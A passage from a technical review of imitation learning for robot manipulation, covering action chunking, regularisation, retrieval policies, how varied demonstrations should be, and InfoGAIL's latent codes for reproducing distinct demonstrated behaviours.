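Here $\pi_E^j$ is the expert for environment $j$, and $s$ is a state the policy reaches in any of the environments. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the weights $w_j(s)$ add up to 1. The experts' demonstrations are available but their policies are not, so discriminators like GAIL's help estimate the differences.

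In a single environment, how often each state and action occurs determines the policy, but the average of these frequencies over several environments may not. GAIL's objective of matching that average therefore isn't enough to guarantee the right behaviour.

Chae and colleagues report much better robustness than standard imitation methods. A less demanding version, which uses demonstrations from several environments but practices in only one, helped less and still performed unsatisfactorily. The full method therefore requires an expert and a simulator for every sampled setting. A single policy must also compromise when experts act differently in the same state. If one expert grips a heavy mug firmly and another holds a paper cup lightly, no policy can match both unless its observations reveal the weight.

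### Why action chunks help

Action chunking needs no extra expert time and no simulator. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that it can prevent compounding errors in a system that is incrementally stable on its own. While the arm carries out a chunk, the policy can't react badly to a small deviation, and the system's stability makes the deviation fade. The rollout error is then at most a constant times the prediction error, and the constant doesn't grow with $H$.

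The chunks must be long enough for the fading to outweigh the effect of each new prediction. Roughly, if a new prediction can multiply a deviation by $K$, a chunk of $\ell$ steps needs $K\gamma^\ell < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that means 16 steps if $K = 5$ and only 38 if $K = 50$. The robot must carry out each predicted chunk in full, without observing again. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in the system its predictions imply, which standard training doesn't enforce.

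Stability depends partly on the type of command the policy outputs. If it outputs gripper positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, the arm is usually stable without further feedback. On a simulated tool-hanging task with such a controller, executing slightly longer action chunks greatly increased success. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking made performance far worse.

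Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks often help for a different reason. A person's next action may depend on what happened earlier, such as how long they have paused, but most policies receive only one or two recent frames. A policy that observes again during a pause can't distinguish a pause that has just begun from one that should have ended. Executing a long chunk takes the robot through the pause.

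To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies that received two frames and predicted 15 actions, then varied how many of the 15 the robot carried out before predicting again. An intermediate number worked best when the policies learned from human demonstrations of a simulated furniture-assembly task, but one action at a time worked best when they learned from a scripted expert whose actions depended only on the two frames the policy received. After random pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements were added to the script, an intermediate number worked best again. The same difference between human and scripted demonstrations appeared in three other simulated tasks.

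Compounding errors still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the simple scripted expert, carrying out four actions between observations worked best, but with 200 or more, observing after every action was best. Zeng and colleagues also ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections per round, but this barely changed the best number of actions for policies trained on history-dependent demonstrations. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not endless hovering, because they came from an expert with the same dependence on history.

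The tool-hanging result seems to conflict with this, because its expert also used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that 100 demonstrations were too few for the tool-hanging policies, or that the expert's failures distorted the training set. Discarding failed runs can make the remaining actions depend on history even if the expert's choices didn't. Neither explanation has been tested directly. ACT's original results came from about 50 human demonstrations per task, so both compounding errors and missing history could have contributed to them.

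Giving the policy a longer history can remove the need for long action chunks. With 1,000 history-dependent scripted demonstrations, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-frame policy carried out six at a time and reached 90.6%. In a real-world task, tipping a single pill out of a bottle, using eight frames with chunks of two actions raised success from 10 to 18 out of 20 trials. The best two-frame policy used chunks of eight and succeeded in 15 trials, which is too close to 18 to show which is better.

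Longer histories also give the policy more opportunity to copy its past actions, the copycat problem described earlier. Zeng and colleagues used a separate image encoder for older frames and sometimes hid the features of recent ones during training. Even so, extending the history from 8 to 12 frames lowered the best success rate on both of their real tasks.

### Penalising inconsistent responses

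Regularisation restricts the policy during training to reduce overfitting. A common method penalises strong responses to any change in the input, but the policy may then respond too little to changes that matter, such as a cup being moved. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes penalising responses that are inconsistent between similar situations.

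Their policies receive a list of measured positions, not images. If the list has $n$ numbers and an action has $m$, the Jacobian $J(s)$ is an $m \times n$ matrix that contains the effect of each input on each part of the action. A small change $\Delta$ in the input changes the action by about $J(s)\Delta$. The squared length of $J(s)\Delta$ is $\Delta^\top A(s)\Delta$, where $A(s) = J(s)^\top J(s)$.

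For each state in a training batch, the method finds the states where the policy responds to the most similar kinds of change and averages their matrices $A$. Christie and colleagues used groups of eight. The eigenvalues $\nu_1 \ge \dots \ge \nu_n$ of the average give the policy's sensitivity in different input directions. If all the states in the group respond to the same $m$ directions, the remaining $n - m$ eigenvalues are zero. The training objective penalises their share of the total:

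$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} + \beta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\sum_{j=m+1}^{n}\nu_j^i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nu_j^i}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so the policy can't lower the penalty by becoming more sensitive in the $m$ main directions instead of less sensitive in the others. For diffusion policies, a matrix describing changes in the distribution of actions replaces $A$.

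Suppose a policy has one action and two inputs, the positions of a cup and a banana. Its Jacobian is $(1, 0.2)$ in one state and $(1, -0.2)$ in another, so moving the banana has opposite effects in the two states. The average matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.04, which gives a penalty of about 4%. If the Jacobian is $(1, 0.2)$ in both states, the penalty is zero even though the policy still responds to the banana. The method therefore discourages erratic responses to irrelevant objects, but wouldn't by itself remove a shortcut that the policy uses the same way in every state.

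The penalty did help when the shortcut was imperfect and the demonstrations therefore contained some evidence against it. Christie and colleagues trained simulated drones to land while irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the landing position, then removed the correlation for testing. With the penalty, diffusion policies landed successfully in 76.6% of runs, up from 59.4%.

They also tested diffusion policies on a real arm that closed a coffee maker, stacked cubes and pushed a pot, with 20 trials per task and condition. When the input included the positions of three irrelevant pieces of fruit, the penalty raised average success from 18% to 57%. Without the fruit, it made almost no difference, at 75.0% compared with 73.3%. The more common penalty on overall sensitivity reduced success to 25% even without the fruit.

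The method needs no new demonstrations, but in a test with 16 inputs, training took about five times as long for a diffusion policy and 6.5 times as long for a simple network. Because of this slowdown, Christie and colleagues haven't tried the method on images, which most of the policies discussed so far use. A policy trained with it also failed to close the coffee maker with the fruit present when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres to the object positions.

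### Retrieving neighbouring demonstrations

A policy can also keep the demonstrations and consult them at run time. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, present a method called DARP that finds the $k$ demonstrated states closest to the current state $s$. For each one, a network receives the demonstrated state $s_i$, its action $a_i$ and the difference $s_i - s$, and proposes an action for the current state. In the basic version, the policy averages the proposals:

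$$\pi(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_\theta(s_i,\, a_i,\, s_i - s)$$

Training minimises the squared difference between this average and the demonstrator's action. A nearest-neighbour lookup table repeats a stored action, whereas DARP can adjust it. On a simulated hopping robot, copying the nearest action scored 712, behaviour cloning scored 2,314 and DARP scored 3,546.

The table gives success rates on manipulation tasks, with 100 simulated trials or 50 real ones.

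| Task | Input | Behaviour cloning | DARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | measured state | 54% | 85% |
| Stacking cubes | measured state | 47% | 72% |
| Threading a needle | measured state | 37% | 63% |
| Stacking cubes | image features | 44% | 75% |
| Threading a needle | image features | 38% | 76% |
| Assembling a table (real arm) | measured state | 44% | 92% |

Pfeifer and colleagues explain the gains as smoothing. They prove that averaging predictions over neighbours has nearly the same effect as penalising the policy for taking different actions in nearby states, at least when actions change gradually with the state. But the proof covers a simpler method in which the network receives only the neighbour's state. DARP's network also receives the difference $s_i - s$, which it can subtract from $s_i$ to recover $s$ exactly. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee smoothing,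 because the network could ignore the neighbours and act as an ordinary cloned policy, much as Guo and colleagues' correction network could cancel the base policy.

The experiments give some support to another explanation. Pfeifer and colleagues examined six pairs of runs in which cloning failed and DARP succeeded. When the runs in a pair began to diverge, the current state was rarer than 99% of the training states, but its differences from the retrieved states were not unusual, so the network had been trained on similar differences, though not on that state.

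DARP needs no extra expert time, but the robot has to store and search the demonstrations while it works. On the simulated stacking task, DARP did best with about 500 neighbours, which means 500 proposals for each decision. It did poorly with few neighbours or random ones. The search compares recent states as well as the current one, and with little or no history DARP did worse than behaviour cloning. If a robot searches by image features, a new tablecloth could make the closest match a demonstration with the cup in the wrong place.

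## Deciding how varied the demonstrations should be

Retrieval and smoothing work with demonstrations that already exist. A team that is still recording can also choose how the demonstrations differ, but more variety isn't always better. If the cup always starts in the same place, and half of the operators pass the bowl on the left and half on the right, a policy trained with squared error steers into the bowl, as in the earlier example.

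The error of such a policy has two parts. Let $\mu(o)$ be the action it predicts for observation $o$, and let $\bar a(o)$ be the average action that the operators chose there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \mu(o)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert a - \bar a(o)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \bar a(o) - \mu(o)\rVert^2$$

Training can reduce the second part. The first part measures how much the operators disagree when they see the same thing, and no single prediction can reduce it. This disagreement accounts for the whole loss of the policy that always hit the bowl.

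Now suppose the cup starts in many places, and the operators agree to pass the bowl on whichever side the cup is. The recordings still contain both routes, but they no longer conflict, because the image shows which one to take. Unlike the first kind of variation, this kind gives the policy more starting positions to learn from without adding conflicting demonstrations of the same situation.

Conflicting routes have a cost even for a diffusion policy, which doesn't average them, because each route has only half of the demonstrations.

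### Why wider coverage can make a policy worse

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, gave an early theory of this trade-off. *Action divergence* is the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same state. *Transition diversity* is the variation in what happens next after the same action in the same state, for example because the cup slides a little in the gripper. If $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the distributions of states that the policy and the demonstrator visit, then

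$$D_{KL}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) \;\le\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi^t}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. In a task with 500 decisions, a disagreement at the first decision counts 500 times as much as one at the last. Recording a wider range of states helps the policy stay on familiar ground, but only if it doesn't make the demonstrator's actions much harder to predict.

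To test this, Belkhale and colleagues used scripted demonstrators on two simulated tasks, steering a point around an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They added noise either to the physics or to the demonstrator's commands, in amounts that spread the recorded states equally. Both kinds of noise push the robot off course, but with noisy physics the recorded command is still the right response to the robot's new position, while noisy commands put errors in the recording itself. With plenty of demonstrations (1,000 for the obstacle and 200 for the nut), noisy commands were only moderately worse than noisy physics. With 10 and 50 demonstrations they were much worse, because the policy had too few examples to average out the errors. This agrees with the earlier advice to record the intended command when adding noise.

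Noise in the physics improved success only up to a point on the nut task. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that beyond it the data became too thin. Suppose $N$ demonstrations pass through the same state, and the next state then varies by Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Even a policy that copies the demonstrator perfectly will land within $\varepsilon$ of a recorded next state with a probability of only

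$$1 - \left(1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)^{d}\right)^{N}$$

With three dimensions, ten demonstrations and $\varepsilon = \sigma$, this is 78%. Doubling the noise lowers it to 19%, and recording 100 demonstrations instead of ten raises it to 88%. (The formula treats the $N$ comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same new state, so it overstates the coverage somewhat.)

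Conflict between demonstrations is hard to measure in human data. In the robomimic recordings, the range of states didn't correlate with success. Policies trained on data from the least experienced operators did worst, even though those operators' actions varied little among nearby states, which should help. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these operators had grasped the nut in several places, a conflict that comparing single actions can miss.

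### New rooms and new objects

The clearest evidence for variety concerns the places and objects in the demonstrations. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 rollouts on real robots. Their two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They trained diffusion policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, objects, or pairs of the two, then tested them only on new ones. Testers scored each step, with a maximum total of 1.

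The distance from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta\, n^{\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training environments, objects or pairs, and $\alpha$ is negative. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 in new environments with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. Since 32 pairs gave about 0.93, this implies that the gap to a perfect score of 1 halves with roughly every fourfold increase in pairs. They haven't tested the prediction, which extrapolates far beyond the data from a line fitted to six points.

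Scores followed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, they stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. More environments also helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain didn't come from quantity alone. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference when there were 16.

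Lin and colleagues therefore recommend 32 environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations. On four tasks, policies trained this way succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of rollouts in eight new environments with new objects. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon. These results also depended on a large pretrained image network. When Lin and colleagues trained a network of the same size from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

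Shi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping*, found a similar pattern for a prosthetic hand that uses a wrist camera to decide when to close. In simulation, success with new objects rose from 27% after training on 10 objects to 42% after training on 75, and training on 100 gave no further gain. Success in new rooms rose from 44% to 57% as the number of training rooms grew from two to eight. Each extra object or room brought extra demonstrations, so these figures don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

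In the same study, one policy overfit to its training scene. It was trained on real recordings, all made at a white table, and succeeded in 98% to 99% of trials in two test scenes but in none of 300 trials in a third. The policy trained in varied simulated rooms succeeded in at least 90% of trials in every scene. The number of rooms may not be the only reason for the difference, since one policy learned from real images and the other from simulated ones.

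### Tasks and robots in the pretraining data

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, asked what to vary when pretraining a VLA that will later learn a specific task. They built three equal-sized subsets of AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations from one type of two-armed robot. The first used only a tenth of the settings, such as particular kitchen counters. The second used the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the final tests. The third took a tenth of the demonstrations of every task.

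After fine-tuning on the same four tasks, the models scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 out of 1. The most varied subset produced the highest score, even though fewer of its demonstrations contained the skills needed for the tests (59%, compared with 71% for the hand-picked tasks). Using the whole collection, ten times as much data, raised the score to 0.58. Sampling from every setting instead of a tenth of them therefore helped about as much as the tenfold increase in data.

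The researchers also conclude that varied scenes matter more than varied skills. With new objects and surroundings, the third subset beat the one with few settings by 0.13 and the one with few tasks by 0.08. This comparison is less controlled, because they chose the tasks for their relevance but the settings at random. Training on a random tenth of the tasks might have given worse results.

Variety in the robots mattered less. The researchers compared two versions of the same model, one pretrained on AgiBot World, which has data from one type of robot, and the other on Open X-Embodiment, which has data from 22, then fine-tuned both for other robots. On a simulated arm, the model with varied pretraining was slightly ahead with 125 demonstrations per task, level with 250 and behind with more. On a real two-armed robot, it scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.43 for the other model. These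 results show that a model can adapt to a new robot without having trained on many kinds. Training on several kinds may not be what lowered the scores, though, because the two datasets also differ in quality and consistency.

### Different speeds along the same path

The same study found that differences between demonstrators can reduce policy performance. Two operators may take different routes or follow the same route at different speeds. Differences in speed make demonstrations conflict even when the route is the same, because most current policies predict action chunks of fixed length.

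Suppose a chunk has 50 commands and lasts one second. Starting from the same image, one operator moves the cup 20 centimetres in that second and another moves it 10. The policy then has two different chunks to copy for the same movement.

Shi, Chen and colleagues correct this before training the policy. They first train a small network $r$ to predict from the camera images how much movement a chunk usually contains, here 15 centimetres. For each recorded chunk, they then find the number of commands $L$ whose total movement $v$ comes closest to the prediction:

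$$L = \arg\min_{L'}\,\big|\,r(o_t) - v(a_{t:t+L'})\,\big|$$

$L$ can be between half and one and a half times the normal chunk length. The fast operator covers 15 centimetres in about 38 commands and the slow one in 75. Interpolation stretches the first sequence and compresses the second, so both become chunks of 50 commands with the same movement.

With the most varied subset, this correction raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53. Using 2.5 times as much pretraining data without the correction also gave 0.53. Correcting only the pretraining data gave 0.49, and correcting only the fine-tuning data gave 0.50. In a separate test on two tasks, 60 corrected demonstrations worked better than 120 uncorrected ones.

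The method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill, and the robot's controller must be able to follow the altered movements accurately. It also doesn't remove pointless pauses. The researchers deliberately kept the variety in routes, which they consider useful, but they didn't test removing it.

### Mixing operators

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used two simulated robomimic tasks to measure the loss from combining operators. They compared how many demonstrations a pair of experienced operators and a pair of inexperienced ones needed to produce the same success rate. On the nut task, with the usual limit of 25 seconds per run, the inexperienced pair needed 1.55 times as many.

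Most of this difference came from slowness. The inexperienced operators' demonstrations were almost twice as long on average, and the policies copied their pace. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. On the other task, moving a can between bins, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so speed explained much less of the gap.

Mixing the groups had a further cost. If each inexperienced demonstration is worth $1/1.55$ of an experienced one, a set with equal numbers from both groups should need

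$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1.55} \approx 1.22$$

times as many demonstrations as a set from the experienced group alone. In fact it needed another 13% on top of that, with a 95% interval of 6% to 21%. To match 40 experienced demonstrations, a team would need about 55 mixed ones instead of the predicted 49. The extra cost was almost the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. It also remained when training drew every demonstration equally often, so it didn't arise because long demonstrations supplied more of the training data.

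Adding worse data doesn't fully explain the loss. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixture succeeded in 47% of runs, while those trained only on inexperienced operators' demonstrations succeeded in 52%. With 40 demonstrations in total, even mixing those of the two experienced operators did worse, on average, than using either one's alone. The difference was large enough to raise a success rate from 40% to about 55%. Guo and colleagues note that these results fit the explanation based on speed, but they didn't test it directly, and different grasps could have the same effect.

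The inexperienced operators' recordings are still worth keeping, though, because adding them to an existing set of experienced demonstrations improved success at every size tested. Adding 40 of them to 40 experienced demonstrations helped about as much as adding 18 more experienced ones. New recordings from inexperienced operators take longer to make and each improves success less, so under the 25-second limit they are the cheaper addition only if those operators earn less than about a quarter of the experienced operators' hourly pay. These figures come from only four people, and the policies received exact object positions instead of images.

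### Geometric Entropy

An operator could also vary the route on purpose. *Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much the shapes of the recorded paths differ and tests how much variety helps. It considers only the parts of a demonstration in which the gripper moves freely, such as the approach to a cup, because contact with an object leaves little choice of path.

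The paths first need a common frame, so that picking up the same cup in two places doesn't count as two shapes. The alignment has four steps:

1. Replace each path with 50 points at equal distances along it. This removes differences in speed.
2. Shift the path so that its last point is at the origin.
3. Rotate it to match the orientation of the target object.
4. Divide all coordinates by the straight-line distance from start to finish.

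If $\bar p_1, \dots, \bar p_{50}$ are the evenly spaced points and the matrix $R$ gives the target's orientation, the last three steps amount to

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{R^\top(\bar p_k - \bar p_{50})}{\lVert \bar p_1 - \bar p_{50}\rVert}$$

Each path is now a list of 150 numbers. The covariance matrix of these lists has eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, each of which gives the amount of variation in one independent direction. With $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_k \lambda_k$, the Geometric Entropy is

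$$H_G = \ln d_{\text{eff}} + \ln\sum_j \lambda_j, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

The number $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and $D$ if the variation is equal in $D$ directions. The second term grows with the total variation. If a task has several free movements, such as reaching for a cup and carrying it, $H_G$ is the average over them, weighted by the number of successful paths.

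A small example uses three points per path instead of 50. In it, all the paths start at (1, 0, 0) and end at the origin after alignment, so only the midpoint varies.

| Midpoints, in equal shares | Eigenvalues above zero | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | $H_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to the left or right | 0.25 | 1 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 to the left, right, above or below | 0.125 and 0.125 | 2 | −0.69 |
| 1 to the left or right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

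Adding two new routes raises the score by 0.69, but making the original detours twice as wide raises it by 1.39. A high score can therefore come from many kinds of path or from a few large detours. Midpoints spread evenly between 0.87 to the left and 0.87 to the right would score −1.39, the same as two separate routes. Luo and colleagues criticise two rival measures for reducing the data to a covariance matrix, but their own measure does the same. Their measure also doesn't account for whether the image shows the policy which route to take, so it doesn't separate coverage from conflict.

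### When varied paths help and when they hurt

Luo and colleagues used a motion planner to create demonstrations with controlled amounts of variety. The simulated arm had to pass through a point on a circle above the target before reaching it. A larger circle gave wider detours, and the point's direction could either vary or stay the same. The table shows $H_G$ for the task of stacking one cube on another.

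| Radius of the circle | $H_G$, any direction | $H_G$, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | – |
| 0.01 | 2.92 | – |
| 0.03 | 3.02 | – |
| 0.05 | 3.18 | 2.91 |
| 0.10 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

Wide detours in one direction add much less entropy than equally wide detours in all directions. The entropy score was stable after 50 to 100 successful demonstrations, so a team can compute it early in a recording session, before training anything.

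They then trained diffusion policies from scratch on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of cube stacking and of inserting a peg into a hole. As $H_G$ increased, success often rose at first and then fell. They argue that if the paths have nearly the same shape, the policy has no examples to follow from a slightly different start, whereas too many shapes give it conflicting routes from the same observation. The initial rise also fits the earlier theorem on spread-out data, because demonstrations with detours cover more positions around the direct path.

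With more demonstrations, the peak moved towards lower $H_G$. A large dataset already covers many starting conditions, so detours add less coverage but still cause conflict. Success on peg insertion, which the policies learned more easily, also fell more sharply after the peak. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on cube stacking, success fell fairly steadily as $H_G$ increased. They suggest that pretraining had already taught the model enough about different movements, so the extra routes only interfered.

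Results on a real arm were similar. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety to train ACT. Success at cube stacking peaked at an $H_G$ of about 3.3. On two easier tasks, putting a toy in a basket and opening a drawer, success only declined as variety increased.

Luo and colleagues summarise this as a rule that the better a policy already is at a task, the less variety it can use. As a rough test, they suggest training first on demonstrations with little variety, since a high success rate would mean that more variety is likely to hurt. The rule is plausible, but they based it on the same results it explains. The evidence comes from two simulated and three real tasks, with three training seeds per setting, and they tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on only one of them. The simulated detours also went in random directions that nothing in the scene indicated, so they were bound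 to conflict. Results could differ for routes that depend on something visible, or for demonstrations generated by reinforcement learning.

### Measuring whole demonstrations

Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, include the images and actions as well as the path. They turn each demonstration into a single curve through a space of image features, robot states and actions, and compute a similarity between every two curves. The similarity is 1 for identical demonstrations and close to 0 for very different ones. If $K$ is the table of similarities for $n$ demonstrations and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the diversity is

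$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of different demonstrations. Suppose a set has 100 demonstrations, 50 identical ones that pass the bowl on the left and 50 identical ones that pass it on the right, and the two kinds have zero similarity. The eigenvalues are then 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective number is two.

The selection method FAKTUAL repeatedly adds the demonstration that increases diversity the most. In tests on a low-cost real arm with SmolVLA, a selected subset did better than the full dataset on three of four tasks. In one of them, the marker the robot had to pick up had usually started on the left, and the selection evened out its positions. But it didn't distinguish five lighting conditions in another task, probably because the image features hardly reflected them. The scores are also the best of 20 checkpoints, so luck may account for some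 of the differences.

Across simulated datasets, diversity and success had correlations of 0.74 to 1.00. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they include subsets of different sizes, and larger subsets usually have both higher diversity and higher success. In a more informative comparison, with random subsets of the same size, the method helped on easy tasks but sometimes did worse than random selection on harder tasks with few demonstrations. Sirigiri and colleagues think that harder tasks need several similar examples of each movement. When the data included poor demonstrations, most methods that judge quality did better, but they need extra models or rollouts.

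This is compatible with the decline Luo and colleagues found at high Geometric Entropy, because their alignment removes differences in object position, which Sirigiri and colleagues' measure can count. A set of demonstrations with many cup positions but one way of reaching for the cup could score high on Sirigiri and colleagues' measure and low on Geometric Entropy.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team can afford 1,600 demonstrations and wants the cup policy to work in kitchens it has never seen. No study has compared all the options under one budget, but together the results support this order:

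1. Record in about 32 kitchens, with a different cup and saucer in each and 50 demonstrations per kitchen. If the budget shrinks, reduce the number of demonstrations per kitchen before the number of kitchens.
2. Within each kitchen, vary where the cup and the arm start. Include starts to the side of the usual path, so that the recordings show how to get back to it. Lin and colleagues found that without varied starting poses for the gripper, policies became too sensitive to where they started.
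3. Agree on one route and a similar pace for each situation that the policy can recognise. If some cups need a different grasp, choose it by something visible, such as the position of the handle. Lin and colleagues also advise standardising how collectors perform the task.
4. Use as few operators as the schedule allows, preferably experienced ones. If their speeds still differ, correct the recordings before training. Keep any usable demonstrations from less experienced operators that already exist, but pay for new ones only if they are cheap enough.
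5. Add deliberate detours last, and only for a policy trained from scratch that still fails often. Start with a small batch and compare rollouts with and without it. For a pretrained VLA, the available evidence favours spending that part of the budget on another kitchen.

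## Adding a diversity term to the imitation objective

Recording better demonstrations takes operators' time. A diversity objective changes the training instead of the demonstrations. The policy might then reproduce every mode in the demonstrations instead of a few. It might produce new behaviours, such as carrying a cup at a height nobody demonstrated. Or it might succeed in an unfamiliar setting, such as a new kitchen. Only this last result would directly show that the policy overfits less, and most studies don't test for it.

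### Why adversarial imitation drops modes

Most of these methods build on GAIL, which rewards the policy when a discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. With an ideal discriminator and no entropy term, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's. Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* that minimising this divergence tends to produce policies that cover only some of the demonstrated modes.

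The bowl example shows why. Let $P_E$ be the demonstrator's distribution over routes, $P_\pi$ the policy's, and $M$ the average of the two. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P_E, P_\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P_E, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P_\pi, M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If half of the demonstrations pass the bowl on each side, a policy that always hits the bowl scores 0.69, because no demonstration does that. A policy that always goes left scores only 0.22. GAIL therefore strongly favours dropping a mode over hitting the bowl, whereas squared error favours the collision. Log loss becomes infinite if the policy gives a demonstrated route zero probability.

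The policy that always goes left could still improve by sometimes going right. An ideal discriminator would assign a left-hand run a 2/3 probability of coming from the policy and a right-hand run a probability of zero, so going right would earn more reward. But the policy learns only from its own runs, so if none of them goes right, it never receives that reward.

GAIL's discriminator also scores single state-action pairs rather than whole runs. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) reports a consequence of this in a driving simulator, where the human demonstrations included overtaking on the left and on the right. GAIL's policy overtook on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it had passed the other car. This matched many of the demonstrated pairs, but the run as a whole resembled neither way of overtaking.

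### A latent code and a network that guesses it

InfoGAIL gives the policy a latent code $c$, so that it becomes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$. With GAIL's objective alone, the policy could ignore the code. Li and colleagues therefore add a second network, $Q$, which tries to guess the code from the behaviour. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a code for each run and keep it fixed until the run ends.
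2. Run the policy with that code.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's.
4. Train $Q$ to guess which code produced each piece of behaviour.
5. Update the policy so that the discriminator mistakes it for the demonstrator more often and $Q$ guesses its code more easily.

The extra reward comes from the *mutual information* between the code and the run $\tau$, which measures how much observing the run reduces uncertainty about the code:

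$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c \mid \tau)\big]$$

Here $H(c)$ is the uncertainty before observing the run, and $P(c \mid \tau)$ is the true probability of the code given the run. Nobody knows that probability, so $Q$ has to stand in for it. For any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c\mid\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid\tau),\,Q(\cdot\mid\tau)\big)\big]$$

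The final term can't be negative. Leaving it out gives a lower bound:

$$L_I = H(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big] \;\le\; I(c;\tau)$$

Raising $L_I$ therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information. InfoGAIL's full objective is the GAIL objective minus $\lambda_1 L_I$, with weight $\lambda_1 > 0$. Training minimises this objective over $Q$ as well as the policy.

Suppose there are two equally likely codes. Before observing the run, the uncertainty is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If $Q$ is right 90% of the time and always gives its guess a probability of 0.9, the average log-probability of the true code is

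$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.325$$

The bound is then $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$, a little over half the maximum of 0.693, which a network reaches if it is always right and certain. A network that guesses at random gives a bound of 0. Overconfidence lowers the bound. If $Q$ is right 90% of the time but gives every guess a probability of 0.99, the bound falls to 0.224.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the runs differ. One code could make the arm go left and the other right. If both made it go left, but one carried the cup a millimetre higher, $Q$ might still identify the code correctly every time. Only the discriminator keeps the differences close to those in the demonstrations, and it may not detect a millimetre.

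In practice, Li and colleagues give $Q$ one state-action pair at a time, because processing whole sequences of camera images would take too much computation. Before training, the engineer also has to choose the number of codes and how often each one occurs.

The InfoGAIL paper mainly tested whether the method could reproduce demonstrated modes. With two codes and 80 human-driven demonstrations, one code came to produce overtaking on the left and the other overtaking on the right. Without any labels, $Q$ sorted 81.9% of the demonstrated pairs into the correct mode, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. On a second task, taking a bend in the inside or outside lane, $Q$ sorted almost all of the pairs correctly. Setting the code halfway between its two values produced a path between the lanes, which is a single example of a new behaviour.

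The same study reports a policy that drove slightly farther on average than the human driver. That policy had no latent code and received an extra reward for driving fast, so its result is not evidence for the diversity term.

### Embedding whole demonstrations

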